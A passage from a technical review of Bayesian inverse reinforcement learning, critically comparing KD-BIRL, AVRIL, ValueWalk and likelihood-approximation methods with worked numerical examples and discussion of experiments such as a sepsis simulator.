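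The relative sizes are harder to test than the signs. An optimal agent with positive weights on both coordinates first moves along the coordinate with the larger weight, because it then collects the larger gain for longer. Demonstrators with weights [1,0.9] and [1,0.1] therefore take the same steps. Apart from ties, this world has only eight optimal policies, one for each combination of the two weights' signs and which weight is larger in magnitude. If KD-BIRL returns a precise ratio, most of that precision must come from the prior, the training rewards or the bandwidth. Both tests use weights of equal size, so they don't test how the method handles a ratio of ten to one.

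With two unknowns, we could also compute an almost exact posterior by brute force and compare it with the kernel method's. A 100 × 100 grid of weights needs 10,000 forward solves, which take about 90 seconds with a discount factor of 0.95.

### The sepsis simulator

The largest test uses a simulator built from MIMIC-III, a database of patient records. The simulator describes a patient by 46 measurements, and each action is a combination of treatments. The simulator's original reward is +15 if the patient leaves hospital successfully and −15 if the patient dies. Mandyam and colleagues replace it with a weighted sum of a few features to give the method something to infer.

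The preprint's first version of the task uses three organ-failure scores as features. The reward at each step is the weighted fall in these scores, with true weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the weighted fall between the first and last scores, so the demonstrator's path affects the total only through the patient's final scores. All three scores come from the same family of scales and probably tend to move together. If so, many sets of positive weights would lead to similar treatments, and an agent could do well without having inferred the true weights.

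For this version, "Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compares 100 rewards sampled from KD-BIRL's posterior with 100 patient trajectories generated by AVRIL. KD-BIRL's EVDs are lower and more concentrated, but the two spreads aren't directly comparable, because each KD-BIRL value averages over several simulated demonstrations for one reward, while AVRIL's values come from individual trajectories that include the randomness of a simulated patient. AVRIL's wider spread is therefore not evidence of greater uncertainty about the reward.

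The second version uses the three features learned by the variational autoencoder described earlier. The preprint reports the EVD for five sets of true weights, with 50 posterior samples from KD-BIRL and 50 trajectories from AVRIL. The last column divides the difference between the averages by its standard error, treating the samples as independent. It is positive when KD-BIRL has the lower (better) average EVD.

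| True weights | KD-BIRL, average EVD (standard deviation) | AVRIL, average EVD (standard deviation) | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.1, 0.2, 0.3] | 5.51 (1.55) | 5.64 (1.2) | 0.5 |
| [0.3, 0.2, 0.5] | 8.58 (2.3) | 9.41 (2.23) | 1.8 |
| [0.5, 0.5, 0.5] | 14.45 (3.09) | 13.25 (3.25) | −1.9 |
| [0.6, 0.8, 1.0] | 21.95 (4.85) | 27.55 (6.49) | 4.9 |
| [0.8, 0.6, 0.4] | 19.15 (7.58) | 19.41 (8.3) | 0.2 |

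KD-BIRL has the lower average in four of the five rows, but the difference is clear only in the fourth row. Mandyam and colleagues partly describe the results as comparable, which is fairer than calling KD-BIRL the winner.

The table also doesn't show whether either method does well. KD-BIRL's EVD rises from 5.5 to 22 mainly because the true weights get larger. In every row, the EVD is between 8.6 and 10.6 times their sum. The random error in the simulated values grows with the weights too. To interpret these numbers, we would need the EVD of a random policy and of the true reward when estimated with fresh simulations.

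The journal version keeps the 46 measurements and three learned features, and uses four training rewards. With Euclidean distance, four is just enough to inform all three weights, provided the rewards don't all lie in one plane. KD-BIRL has the lowest EVD of the methods compared when there are fewer than 1,000 test demonstrations. This makes sense because the related tasks help most when the test task has little data, while errors in the kernel estimate matter more as test demonstrations accumulate. This result is the best experimental support for the method, because Mandyam and colleagues recommend using it when demonstrations are scarce.

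### What the comparison with AVRIL measures

We can't tell from the sepsis result whether KD-BIRL makes better use of data than AVRIL, because the two methods receive different data. KD-BIRL gets demonstrations from the training tasks, labelled with their rewards, while standard AVRIL gets only the test demonstrations. Mandyam and colleagues include a version of AVRIL that uses the training data, but only to fit its prior. That prior can indicate which rewards are likely, but not how a demonstrator with each reward behaves, which KD-BIRL learns from the same data.

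The preprint's scoring gives KD-BIRL a further advantage in the sepsis task. For each reward sampled from KD-BIRL, the researchers train an optimal agent in the simulator. For AVRIL, they use the policy it learned from demonstrations alongside the reward. A poor AVRIL score could therefore come from a poor reward or from a policy that was never trained in the simulator. Training an agent in the simulator on AVRIL's inferred reward would remove this difference, if that reward can be written in a form the simulator accepts.

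The setting α = 1 may also hold AVRIL back, since the demonstrators are optimal. The training tasks could have supplied a better value.

A simpler baseline would test whether the kernel estimate adds anything. It would calculate how probable the test demonstrations are under each training task, pick the task that makes them most probable, and plan with that task's reward. This uses the same labelled data but no reward kernel or MCMC. With only four training rewards, it might do nearly as well as KD-BIRL. If it did, the improvement over AVRIL would come from having the extra data, not from interpolating between the rewards.

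The experiments run the original Bayesian method only on the smallest grids. In the preprint, Mandyam and colleagues reasonably leave it out of the sepsis comparison because of how much computation it requires, but without it the larger experiments have no reference posterior. AVRIL can't serve as the reference because its posterior is too narrow, according to Bajgar and colleagues (2026). None of the experiments tests calibration, which is whether the true reward falls inside a posterior's 90% intervals about 90% of the time.

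### Outside assessments

Two papers by developers of competing methods comment on KD-BIRL. In the first, Bajgar and colleagues (2024) object that it depends on access to the environment. The experiments by Mandyam and colleagues don't resolve this objection, because they all use training demonstrations generated in a simulator. They therefore don't test the journal version's case for using ready-made demonstrations.

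The preprint's claims about such data are more cautious than the journal version's argument might suggest. According to the preprint, the method is best suited to simulated environments, and using it on past clinical decisions would need more work. Researchers would need demonstrations from several clinicians and a record of which clinician took each action. An experiment with real, ready-made training data would answer the objection far better than another simulation.

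In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues wrote that KD-BIRL "can still only address very small problems". This is accurate if size means the number of unknowns in the reward. The sepsis task has three unknowns and the 10 × 10 grid has two. With 25, KD-BIRL already makes visible errors, whereas ValueWalk sampled a posterior over 144 separate rewards in the 2024 experiments. The description is less accurate if size means the number of measurements in a state, because KD-BIRL can handle a patient with 46 measurements by first compressing them with a network.

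## Other estimates from simulated behaviour

KD-BIRL avoids forward solves during sampling because it fixes its training rewards in advance. Several other methods also replace the exact likelihood with an estimate, but some of them still need a forward solve for every proposed reward. Those methods only remove the need for a formula for the probability of the data.

| Method | Forward solves | What it avoids |
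|---|---|---|
| Simulating until the behaviour matches | One per proposed reward | Calculating the probability of the data |
| Interpolating the likelihood between rewards | One per reward used in the fit | Solves during sampling |
| Averaging values from earlier MCMC steps | One Bellman update per proposal | Most of each solve |
| Estimating choice probabilities from the data | One linear system for all rewards | The search for a best policy |
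| Sampling trajectories | None, if the sample covers the right ones | The sum over all trajectories |
| Neural estimate of the likelihood or posterior | One per training reward | Solves during sampling |
| Neural policy that takes the reward as an input | One long training run | Separate solves |

### Simulating until the behaviour matches

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) draws a reward from the prior, simulates a demonstrator with that reward, and keeps the reward if the simulated behaviour matches the observed behaviour. The kept rewards are samples from the posterior, because ABC keeps each reward it draws with probability proportional to that reward's likelihood.

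Suppose eight of ten observed choices in the two-state world lead to B, and α = 1. The probability that a simulated batch of ten choices also has exactly eight leading to B is 0.30 at d = 1.54 and 0.044 at d = 0. Both probabilities are 45 times the likelihoods calculated earlier, because eight choices of B can occur in 45 different orders. This factor is the same for every reward, so it cancels when the posterior is normalised. Matching the exact order would give the same posterior but accept fewer than 1% of simulations even at the best d.

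With a flat prior on d between −5 and 5, about 7% of the draws produce a match, so a thousand posterior samples take about 14,500 simulations. We could accept more draws by counting seven, eight or nine choices of B as a match. The match probability at d = 1.54 then rises to 0.77, but the posterior becomes too wide, with the likelihood of d = 3 relative to d = 1.54 rising from 0.35 to 0.62.

We need a demonstrator's policy to simulate it, so each of those 14,500 draws generally requires a forward solve. This makes ABC a poor substitute for a likelihood formula, but it is useful when the observer sees too little of the behaviour to write a convenient one down. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017) gives the example of a commuter who chooses a route partly for the scenery, while the observer knows only how long the journey took. The exact likelihood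 is then a sum over every route that could have taken that long, and the number of routes grows exponentially with their length.

They tested this on a grid where an agent walks from a random edge cell to the centre. The cells have two or three types of terrain, each with an unknown penalty, and the observer sees only the starting cell and the number of steps. They compared the exact sum with ABC and a Monte Carlo estimate on 9 × 9 and 11 × 11 grids, where the exact sum was feasible if they left out paths longer than 12 steps. Over 30 repetitions, the three methods showed no statistically significant difference in how close the inferred penalties were to the true ones or in how well they predicted path lengths. These measures mostly test the centre of the estimated distribution, not its width.

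Kangasrääsiö and Kaski also applied ABC to people searching for an item in a drop-down menu, using only completion times and whether the item was present. They inferred how long each eye fixation lasts, how long selecting an item takes, and how often people remember the menu's layout. The posterior put fixations at around 260 milliseconds and left more uncertainty about the other two quantities. With the most probable values, the model predicted an average search time of 980 milliseconds when the item was present, compared with 970 in the data. It was less accurate for eye movements, which they hadn't used in the fit, predicting 3.1 per search when people made 2.2.

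### When a noisy likelihood still gives the exact posterior

We can run several simulations and use them to estimate the likelihood, instead of accepting or rejecting a single one. In the two-state example, we simulate M batches of ten choices at the proposed d. Our estimate, L̂, is the share of batches in which exactly eight choices lead to B. It is unbiased even when M = 1, meaning that its average over all possible simulations equals the true match probability.

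An MCMC walk that uses L̂ in place of the likelihood still has the exact posterior as its target. This method is called pseudo-marginal MCMC. Let u stand for the random numbers used in a simulation and g(u|R) for their distribution. With symmetric proposals, the walk proposes R′, draws u′ from g(u′|R′), and moves with probability

min{1, p(R′) L̂(R′,u′) / [p(R) L̂(R,u)]}.

This is an ordinary MCMC walk over pairs (R,u), which it visits in proportion to p(R) g(u|R) L̂(R,u). If we ignore u and look only at the rewards, each R appears in proportion to

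p(R) Σ_u g(u|R) L̂(R,u) = p(R) L(R),

where L(R) is the true likelihood. This is the posterior up to a constant. The walk has to store L̂ for the current reward and reuse it until it moves. If it estimates the current likelihood afresh at every step, the argument no longer holds.

With M = 1, L̂ is either 0 or 1. Under a flat prior, a walk that already has a match accepts a proposal of d = 1.54 with probability 0.30, whereas a walk with the exact likelihood would always accept it. With M = 100, the typical error in L̂ at d = 1.54 is 15% of its value, and the walk rejects far fewer good proposals. An overestimate can still keep the walk at one reward for many steps, so noise slows the sampler, but it doesn't change the target distribution. All M batches come from the same policy, so increasing M requires no extra forward solves.

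The estimate can easily become biased by accident. Suppose we observe two choices that lead to B, and estimate the probability p of such a choice from ten simulated ones. Squaring the estimate gives p² + p(1 − p)/10 on average, instead of p². This is 4% too high at d = 1 (0.526 instead of 0.506) and 10% too high at d = 0. The bias depends on the reward, so it doesn't cancel. Using separate simulations for each observed choice would remove it.

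Kangasrääsiö and Kaski use the same simulated paths for all their observations, so their estimate has this bias. They also add 1/M to the estimated probability of each observation, where M is the number of simulated paths. Otherwise, a single observation that is impossible under every simulated path would make the whole likelihood zero. With 1,000 paths, an observation with a true probability of 0.001 is treated as twice as probable as it is. Both biases shrink as M grows, but an MCMC walk that uses this estimate is only approximate.

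KD-BIRL's estimate is also biased. It is a ratio of two kernel estimates, and the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. Smoothing adds further bias, which made the earlier two-state estimates wrong even with unlimited training data. Drawing a new training set at every MCMC step would therefore require new solves and still leave the sampler targeting the wrong distribution. In practice the sampler uses one training set throughout, so a longer run reduces sampling error but doesn't correct the likelihood.

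A kernel estimate can still speed up exact sampling when we can afford some forward solves. In a method called delayed acceptance, the walk first accepts or rejects each proposal using the posterior density from the cheap estimate, p̂. It runs a forward solve only for proposals that pass, and accepts those with probability

min{1, [p(R′|D)/p̂(R′|D)] / [p(R|D)/p̂(R|D)]}.

The second step corrects the errors of the first, so the walk again targets the exact posterior, as long as the estimate gives every possible reward a nonzero density. With a good estimate, most of the solves go to proposals that the walk will accept, but with a poor one the walk moves slowly.

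### Interpolating the likelihood between rewards

If the reward has only a few unknowns, the log-likelihood often varies smoothly enough with them that we can compute it at some rewards and interpolate between them. The interpolating function is called a surrogate. Both studies described here use a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted value and its uncertainty at every reward. They choose where to compute the likelihood by Bayesian optimisation, which favours rewards that look promising or lie in unexplored regions.

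Kangasrääsiö and Kaski used 200 evaluations for two terrain penalties and 600 for three, training a policy by reinforcement learning for each evaluation. They then drew 10,000 MCMC samples from the surrogate without further training. When they used only the surrogate's predicted value, the posterior was often unrealistically narrow because it ignored the uncertainty between the evaluated rewards. For the exact and Monte Carlo likelihoods, they therefore drew a random surface from the Gaussian process at each MCMC step and calculated the acceptance ratio from it.

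This fix is sensible, but it isn't pseudo-marginal MCMC, because the Gaussian process models the log of the likelihood, and exponentiating a symmetric error biases the likelihood upward. If the log-likelihood has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the likelihood is too high by a factor of e^0.5, or 1.65, on average. The factor is larger where the surrogate is less certain, so the bias favours rewards the search has hardly explored.

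An ordinary Gaussian process compares rewards by Euclidean distance, which is a poor guide to how similar the resulting behaviour is. Balakrishnan and colleagues, in their 2020 NeurIPS paper, solve this by comparing rewards through their effect on trajectories. For each demonstrated trajectory τ, they generate a fixed set of random trajectories with the same start and length. They then describe a reward by the number

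ρ(R) = exp(G(τ;R)) / [exp(G(τ;R)) + Σ_τ′ exp(G(τ′;R))],

where the sum runs over the random trajectories and G is the total discounted reward, as before. Several demonstrations give several such numbers, and the Gaussian process uses the distance between these lists instead of the distance between the rewards.

Suppose a demonstrator in the two-state world starts in A, moves to B and stays there, and we compare this with one random trajectory that stays in A. Over the three states visited, the reward (0,1) gives totals of 1.71 and 0, so ρ = 0.847. The reward (5,6) adds 13.55 to both totals, which leaves ρ unchanged. The two rewards are equivalent, and ρ correctly reflects this even though they are about 7 apart in Euclidean distance. Computing ρ needs no forward solve, so KD-BIRL could also use it to measure how close two rewards are.

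Doubling the reward to (0,2) raises ρ to 0.968. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This objection applies if the demonstrator is strictly optimal, but doubling the reward does change the behaviour of a maximum-entropy or Boltzmann demonstrator, so ρ should change too.

The experiments measured how often each method found a reward whose policy did as well as the demonstrator, and how many iterations it took. The table gives the results for a 6 × 6 grid and for a real road network with artificial trips.

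| Method | Grid: success | Grid: iterations | Roads: success | Roads: iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate using ρ | 70% | 16.0 | 100% | 2.0 |
| Surrogate using Euclidean distance (RBF kernel) | 50% | 30.0 | 80% | 9.5 |
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | 80% | 630.5 | 80% | 98 |

Each iteration of the surrogate search needs a full policy optimisation, so the method saves computation by needing fewer iterations. The iteration counts vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 15.6 for the first figure in the grid's iterations column and 736.9 for the last. The comparison also favours the surrogate, because its search only has to find one good reward, while MCMC has to sample the whole posterior. The surrogate does show where other good rewards lie, and Balakrishnan and colleagues found several regions that the MCMC run had missed. To get a posterior, a user would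 still have to combine the surrogate with a prior and sample from the result.

In a simulated robot task, the search found rewards with higher likelihoods as it continued, but the robot's success rate fell. The inferred reward function had begun to reward the robot for being anywhere within a large distance of the target. A more accurate surrogate wouldn't prevent this, because the wrong reward does have a higher likelihood.

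### Averaging values from earlier MCMC steps

A surrogate reuses likelihoods, and economists have found a way to reuse the values from which the likelihood is calculated. The computation needed to solve a dynamic choice model at every step had long held back Bayesian estimation, and Norets credits Imai, Jain and Ching with being the first to address the problem. *A Practitioner's Guide to Bayesian Estimation of Discrete Choice Dynamic Programming Models*, a companion paper, says that the conventional approach leaves most of the information from past iterations unused in the current one.

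In the algorithm of Imai, Jain and Ching (2009), in *Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, each step of the walk does the following:

1. Propose new parameters near the current ones.
2. Estimate the value of every possible next state by averaging the values stored at earlier steps, with more weight on steps whose proposed parameters were similar.
3. Put this average into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation once, and use the resulting action values to calculate the likelihood.
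4. Accept or reject the proposal, and store its new values for later steps.

The average in step 2 has the same form as the Nadaraya-Watson estimator behind KD-BIRL, but it averages values instead of behaviour. Suppose earlier steps in the two-state world stored accurate values for d = −1 and d = 5, and the walk now proposes d = 2, halfway between them. The difference in value between B and A is −1 in one case and 5 in the other, so the average is 2, which is exactly right. With α = 1, the predicted probability of heading for B is sigmoid(1.8) = 0.858, also exactly right. Averaging the behaviour instead would give (0.289 + 0.989)/2 = 0.639.

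In larger worlds, averaging values isn't exact either, because the slope of Q* changes where the optimal policy changes. But unlike KD-BIRL's training rewards, which stay where the user put them, the stored parameters come from the walk itself. They become densest where the posterior is high, so the approximation improves as the run continues.

Imai and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated firms that decide each period whether to enter or leave a market. Profits per unit of capital had unobserved differences between firms, so a conventional method had to solve a separate problem for each firm. With 100 firms, 100 periods and 10,000 MCMC steps, the algorithm took about 4 hours, compared with about 31 hours for MCMC with full solves and 21 hours for maximum likelihood.

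The new algorithm also gave more accurate estimates. The true average profit coefficient was 0.2. Over 50 simulated data sets, the new algorithm's posterior mean averaged 0.201, while maximum likelihood gave 0.170. Part of that gap arose because maximum likelihood used only 100 random draws to average over the differences between firms, and more draws would have taken even longer. In a simpler version where all firms were alike, maximum likelihood with full solves did better than the new algorithm.

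The advantage grows when the decision-maker is patient. In a follow-up comparison that Imai and colleagues cite, raising the discount factor from 0.6 to 0.98 made conventional estimation take 20 times as long. It did not change the running time of their algorithm, which applies the Bellman equation once per step in either case.

The walk isn't a Markov chain, because its acceptance probability depends on everything it has stored, so standard MCMC theory doesn't apply. Imai and colleagues had to prove separately that the samples converge to the true posterior. For J parameters, the proof requires the bandwidth h to shrink slowly enough that N h^(9J) grows without limit, where N is the number of stored steps in the average. With two parameters, halving the bandwidth takes over 260,000 times as many stored steps. In their examples they kept the bandwidth at 0.02 and averaged over at most a few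 thousand steps, so their good results come more from smooth value functions and a concentrated posterior than from the limit in the theorem. They warn that the average may become inaccurate when there are many parameters, and suggest changing only four or five at a time.

### Estimating choice probabilities first

An older method from economics, published by Hotz and Miller in 1993, avoids solving for the best policy. According to Imai and colleagues, this family of methods recovers the values from the choices people actually make in each state.

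The calculation is simple for a soft-optimal demonstrator. We first estimate p̂(a|s), the probability of each action in each state, from the demonstrations. If the demonstrator goes on choosing in this way, the values satisfy

V(s) = R(s) + (1/α) H(p̂(·|s)) + γ Σ_a p̂(a|s) Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′).

This equation has no maximum or log-sum-exp, so it is linear in V. In matrix form, V = (I − γT^p̂)^(−1) (R + H/α), where T^p̂ contains the transition probabilities under the estimated choices. The inverse doesn't depend on the reward, so we compute it once and then only multiply by this matrix for each candidate reward. On the 144-state grid, that takes about 21,000 multiplications, compared with 15 million operations for a forward solve. Putting the resulting values into the softmax gives the likelihood.

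However, errors in p̂ affect the values. In the two-state world with α = 1, the exact difference in value between B and A is d. Suppose that by chance the demonstrator heads for B in 60% of its choices from A and 90% from B. The equation then gives a difference of (d − 0.348)/0.73, which is 0.89 at d = 1 and 3.63 at d = 3. If the two frequencies are equal, the estimated difference is correct whatever their common value.

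We also need to know the transition probabilities and have p̂ for every state the demonstrator might reach. With 144 states, 50 demonstrations aren't enough to estimate p̂ everywhere without some smoothing. And if the demonstrators differ in ways the observer can't see, the frequencies describe a mixture of them. Imai and colleagues cite this last difficulty as a reason to prefer an approach based on the full solution.

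Treating the estimate p̂ as exact makes the posterior too narrow. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes a Bayesian version for several interacting agents. It first infers a posterior over policies, then averages over those policies to get the posterior over rewards, which therefore reflects the uncertainty about the choice probabilities.

### Sampling trajectories for the maximum-entropy sum

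The maximum-entropy model needs the sum Z(R) over all trajectories, and we can estimate this sum from a sample. If we draw M trajectories from a distribution b(τ) that covers all the possible ones, then

Ẑ(R) = (1/M) Σ_m q(τ_m) exp(α G(τ_m;R)) / b(τ_m)

is an unbiased estimate of Z(R). This is called importance sampling. If we generate the trajectories by following some known policy in the environment, the transition probabilities appear in both q and b and cancel. We therefore need a simulator but no formula for the transitions. The same trajectories also serve for every candidate reward, so no forward solve is necessary.

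Random trajectories rarely resemble those of a demonstrator with strong preferences. For example, in the two-state world with α = 1 and d = 1, a sample of 1,000 ten-move trajectories with randomly chosen actions is worth about 440 trajectories drawn from the model. At d = 5 it is worth fewer than four, because a handful of trajectories that mostly stay in B carry nearly all the weight. Longer trajectories and larger worlds make the problem much worse.

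Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning introduced importance sampling to cope with unknown transitions, according to *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019). Guided cost learning, a later method, uses reinforcement learning to move the sampling policy towards trajectories with higher rewards. This makes the importance weights more even, but it brings back part of the planning that sampling was meant to avoid. It also usually returns a single reward instead of a posterior.

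Bayesian inference has a further problem, because the likelihood of n demonstrations contains 1/Z(R)^n, and although Ẑ is unbiased, 1/Ẑ is too large on average. If Ẑ is equally likely to be half or one and a half times the true value, 1/Ẑ averages 1.33 times the correct figure. With ten demonstrations and the same Ẑ for all of them, the average of 1/Ẑ^10 is over 500 times too high. Ẑ is also noisier for more extreme rewards, so the error inflates their likelihood most. Using this estimate directly in pseudo-marginal MCMC would therefore give the wrong posterior.

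### Neural networks trained on many rewards

A neural network can replace the kernels in KD-BIRL. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, distinguishes three main approaches by what the network estimates. In each, we simulate behaviour under many training rewards and train the network on the resulting pairs of rewards and behaviour.

- Neural likelihood estimation learns p(behaviour|R). We then combine it with the prior and run MCMC or variational inference, as in KD-BIRL.
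- Neural ratio estimation learns p(behaviour|R)/p(behaviour). A network can do this by learning to tell real pairs from pairs in which we have shuffled the rewards. The denominator is p(D), which cancels in MCMC.
- Neural posterior estimation learns p(R|behaviour) directly, so we need no MCMC for a new demonstrator.

In the two-state world, suppose half the training demonstrators have d = 1 and half have d = −1. A single choice that leads to B has a ratio of 0.711/0.5 = 1.42 for d = 1 and 0.58 for d = −1. A posterior network trained on the same choices should return probabilities of 0.711 for d = 1 and 0.289 for d = −1. In neural posterior estimation, the distribution of training rewards acts as the prior, so changing the prior later requires a correction or new training.

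According to *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), posterior networks often use normalising flows, which reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one. This makes the networks more flexible than a weighted average of training densities. But they usually need many training rewards, and without existing data each reward requires a forward solve. At ten hours per solve, 10,000 training rewards would take more than 11 years on one machine. Labelled demonstrations from only four related tasks vary far too little to train such a network.

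*MAVRL* (2026) also trains networks to perform the inference itself. It uses variational inference to learn an approximate posterior over rewards from several types of human feedback. This avoids summing over possible feedback choices and over all reward functions, but it may still require forward solves when the feedback consists of demonstrations.

A neural network can also replace the demonstrator's planning and leave the statistical inference unchanged. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) does this for tasks such as throwing a bean bag at a target. A person sees the distance imprecisely, combines this with a prior belief about likely distances, and chooses a throw that minimises an expected cost. The network takes the person's assumed costs, beliefs and uncertainties, together with what they saw, and returns the best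 action. Training minimises the expected cost directly over many different settings, so nobody has to compute optimal actions for the network to imitate.

Training the network took ten minutes. Drawing 20,000 posterior samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo then took ten seconds for a data set of 60 trials. To check the accuracy, Straub and colleagues used a quadratic cost, for which a formula gives the best action. They simulated 100 people with different parameters and inferred the parameters twice, once with the formula and once with the network. The posterior means were equally close to the true values, which is good evidence that the network's errors had little effect on the estimates in this task.

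The network also made it practical to study what can be inferred from behaviour. A person who throws short may believe that targets tend to be near, or may especially dislike overshooting. The posterior from one experimental condition couldn't separate a person's beliefs from their costs. In a similar simulation with a cost of effort, 45 trials at each of two levels of visual uncertainty separated them better than 90 trials at a single level, because beliefs affect behaviour more when the person sees less clearly.

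These are single decisions, with no later states to plan for. Daptardar and colleagues extend the idea to sequential tasks by training one Q-function and one policy that take the reward and the parameters of the dynamics as inputs. Their simulated agents steer towards a target that flashes briefly and disappears, with only a noisy sense of their own movement. After training the Q-function and policy across the whole range of parameters, the researchers infer an agent's parameters by following the gradient of the likelihood, without solving the task again for each candidate. They report recovering the true parameters to within the precision the data allow.

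These methods find the most probable parameters and estimate their uncertainty from the curvature of the likelihood. When the agent's sensory observations are unknown, they also fill in the most probable ones instead of averaging over all the possibilities, which can make the result look too certain. A user could get a full posterior by using the trained policy in an MCMC sampler, but any error in the policy would then affect the posterior. To measure that error, the user could solve the task separately for a few reward functions and compare the resulting action probabilities with the network's.

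## Working with Q-values instead of rewards

In 2019, Brown and Niekum saw two ways to make Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning practical in large worlds: compute optimal Q-values faster, or use a likelihood that doesn't need them. A third way is to search over Q-values instead of rewards. Computing Q-values from a reward takes a forward solve, but recovering the reward from Q-values takes only one step, so this approach can keep the Boltzmann likelihood without ever running a forward solve.

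### From Q-values to rewards in one step

If we let the reward depend on the action and rearrange the Bellman equation, we get

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q*(s′,a′).

In the two-state world, the best Q-values are 9 in A and 10 in B, so the four Q-values from the start yield the original rewards.

| State and action | Q-value | Discounted best value of next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
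| A, stay | 8.1 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0 |
| A, move | 9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 |
| B, stay | 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 1 |
| B, move | 9.1 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 1 |

On the 144-state grid, this takes about as many operations as one sweep of value iteration, or 1/180 of a forward solve.

We can take any table of numbers as Q-values and solve the Bellman equation for the reward. For each reward, exactly one set of Q-values satisfies the equation, so our numbers must be the optimal Q-values for the reward we found. The same is true of soft-optimal behaviour, with a log-sum-exp in place of the maximum. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) uses this to fit a single soft Q-function to demonstrations and derive both a policy and a reward from it. It returns one reward, with no measure of uncertainty.

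Most tables of Q-values imply a reward that depends on the action. For example, if we raise the value of staying in A from 8.1 to 8.5, staying there has a reward of 0.4, while moving still has a reward of 0. When we know that the reward depends only on the state, we can search over the state values V(A) and V(B) instead. If V(A) = 9 and V(B) = 10, subtracting 0.9 × 10 from each gives a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B.

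If we add 5 to both Q-values in A, the 5 cancels in the likelihood, but the implied rewards become 0.5 for staying in A, 5 for moving out of A, 1 for staying in B and −3.5 for moving out of B. Only the prior lets us judge this table less plausible than the original. Without the prior, we would just be fitting a model that predicts actions, which is known as behavioural cloning.

### AVRIL: a distribution over rewards, but one Q-function

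AVRIL, which Chan and van der Schaar introduced in 2021, trains two neural networks together. One takes a state, or a state and an action, and returns the mean and variance of a normal distribution q over its reward. The other returns Q-values. For each observed transition from (s,a) to the next pair (s′,a′), the training objective adds

log p(a|s,Q) − KL(q(R(s,a)) ‖ p(R(s,a))) + λ log q(Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′)).

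The first term is the Boltzmann log-likelihood, and the second keeps the reward distribution close to the prior. The third links the networks by penalizing Q-values whose implied reward is improbable under q. Chan and van der Schaar started with a strict limit on how improbable the implied reward could be, then turned it into this penalty, whose weight λ the user chooses. They use the demonstrator's actual next action a′ instead of the best one, so the Q-values describe the expected return if the demonstrator keeps behaving as it does.

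AVRIL trains both networks only once, but Chan and van der Schaar call this shortcut "theoretically suspect" because a single Q-function can't reflect a distribution of rewards. In the two-state example with eight choices of B out of ten, a flat prior and α = 1, the posterior for d has a standard deviation of about 1. A single Q-function has only one gap between the actions, and so only one d, and AVRIL ties the reward distribution to that value.

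The remaining width comes mostly from λ. Suppose the implied reward for a pair equals the prior mean, and the network can set the variance v freely. If the prior variance is v_0, the terms that depend on v are

½[(1 − λ) log v − v/v_0],

which is largest at v = (1 − λ)v_0. With λ = 0.5, half the prior variance remains, whether we have ten demonstrations or 10,000. With λ = 1 or more, the variance collapses to zero. A Bayesian posterior should instead narrow as the demonstrations accumulate.

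Bajgar and colleagues (2026) observed the same sensitivity on a 3 × 3 grid, using a version of AVRIL adapted to use known transitions. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation of the reward was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where MCMC gave values between 40 and 64. Raising λ to 0.5 left almost no variance in eight states, and lowering it to 0.1 essentially returned the prior. They found no guidance in the AVRIL paper on how to choose λ.

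AVRIL is more convincing as a way to imitate a demonstrator. Chan and van der Schaar tested it on intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, where it predicted each day whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. In a harder version, it also had to predict whether they would give antibiotics. It had the highest accuracy and average precision of the methods they compared. The inferred reward for ventilation rose as a patient's blood oxygen fell below average, which makes clinical sense. But nobody knows the doctors' true reward, so we can't use these records to check whether AVRIL's uncertainty about it is right.

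### ValueWalk: sampling the Q-values

Treating the Q-values as uncertain too removes the cause of AVRIL's narrow posterior. ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues published in 2024, runs Hamiltonian Monte Carlo over Q-values. For each set of Q-values it tries, it does the following:

1. Calculate the rewards that the Q-values imply.
2. Use the rewards to calculate the prior density, and the Q-values to calculate the likelihood.
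3. Multiply the two to get the posterior density, up to a constant, and calculate its gradient.

When the sampler accepts a set of Q-values, it stores the implied rewards with them. Bajgar and colleagues prove that the stored rewards also form a valid MCMC chain for the reward posterior.

Step 2 needs a correction, because the user specifies the prior over rewards and the sampler moves through Q-values. Equal-sized regions of Q-values can correspond to regions of rewards of very different sizes. The usual change-of-variables formula accounts for this:

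p_Q(Q) = p_R(R) × det(I − γP̄), with R = (I − γP̄)Q

P̄ is the matrix of transition probabilities between state-action pairs when the next action is the best one under Q. The determinant measures how much the mapping from Q-values to rewards shrinks or stretches volume. It is always positive and changes only when the best action in some state changes, so a program can store and reuse it.

In the two-state world, the determinant has one of three values.

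| Best actions under Q | Determinant |
|---|---|
| Head for B, or head for A | 0.1 |
| Always stay | 0.01 |
| Always move | 0.19 |

If the reward depends only on the state, only the first row applies, apart from ties, and the determinant cancels in the acceptance ratio. If the reward can depend on the action, all four policies are possible, and leaving out the determinant would make "always stay" ten times too probable relative to "head for B". Bajgar and colleagues report that leaving it out made no significant difference in practice, but this example suggests keeping it in small worlds, where it is quick to compute.

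The method also replaces the maximum with a softmax-weighted average to make the calculation differentiable. The determinant formula treats the softmax weights as fixed, so it is only approximate in this version.

In a continuous world, a neural network outputs the Q-values, and the sampler samples the network's weights. The number of weights no longer matches the number of rewards, so there is no square matrix to take the determinant of, and the continuous algorithm leaves the determinant out. The sampler's effective prior therefore differs somewhat from the one the user wrote down.

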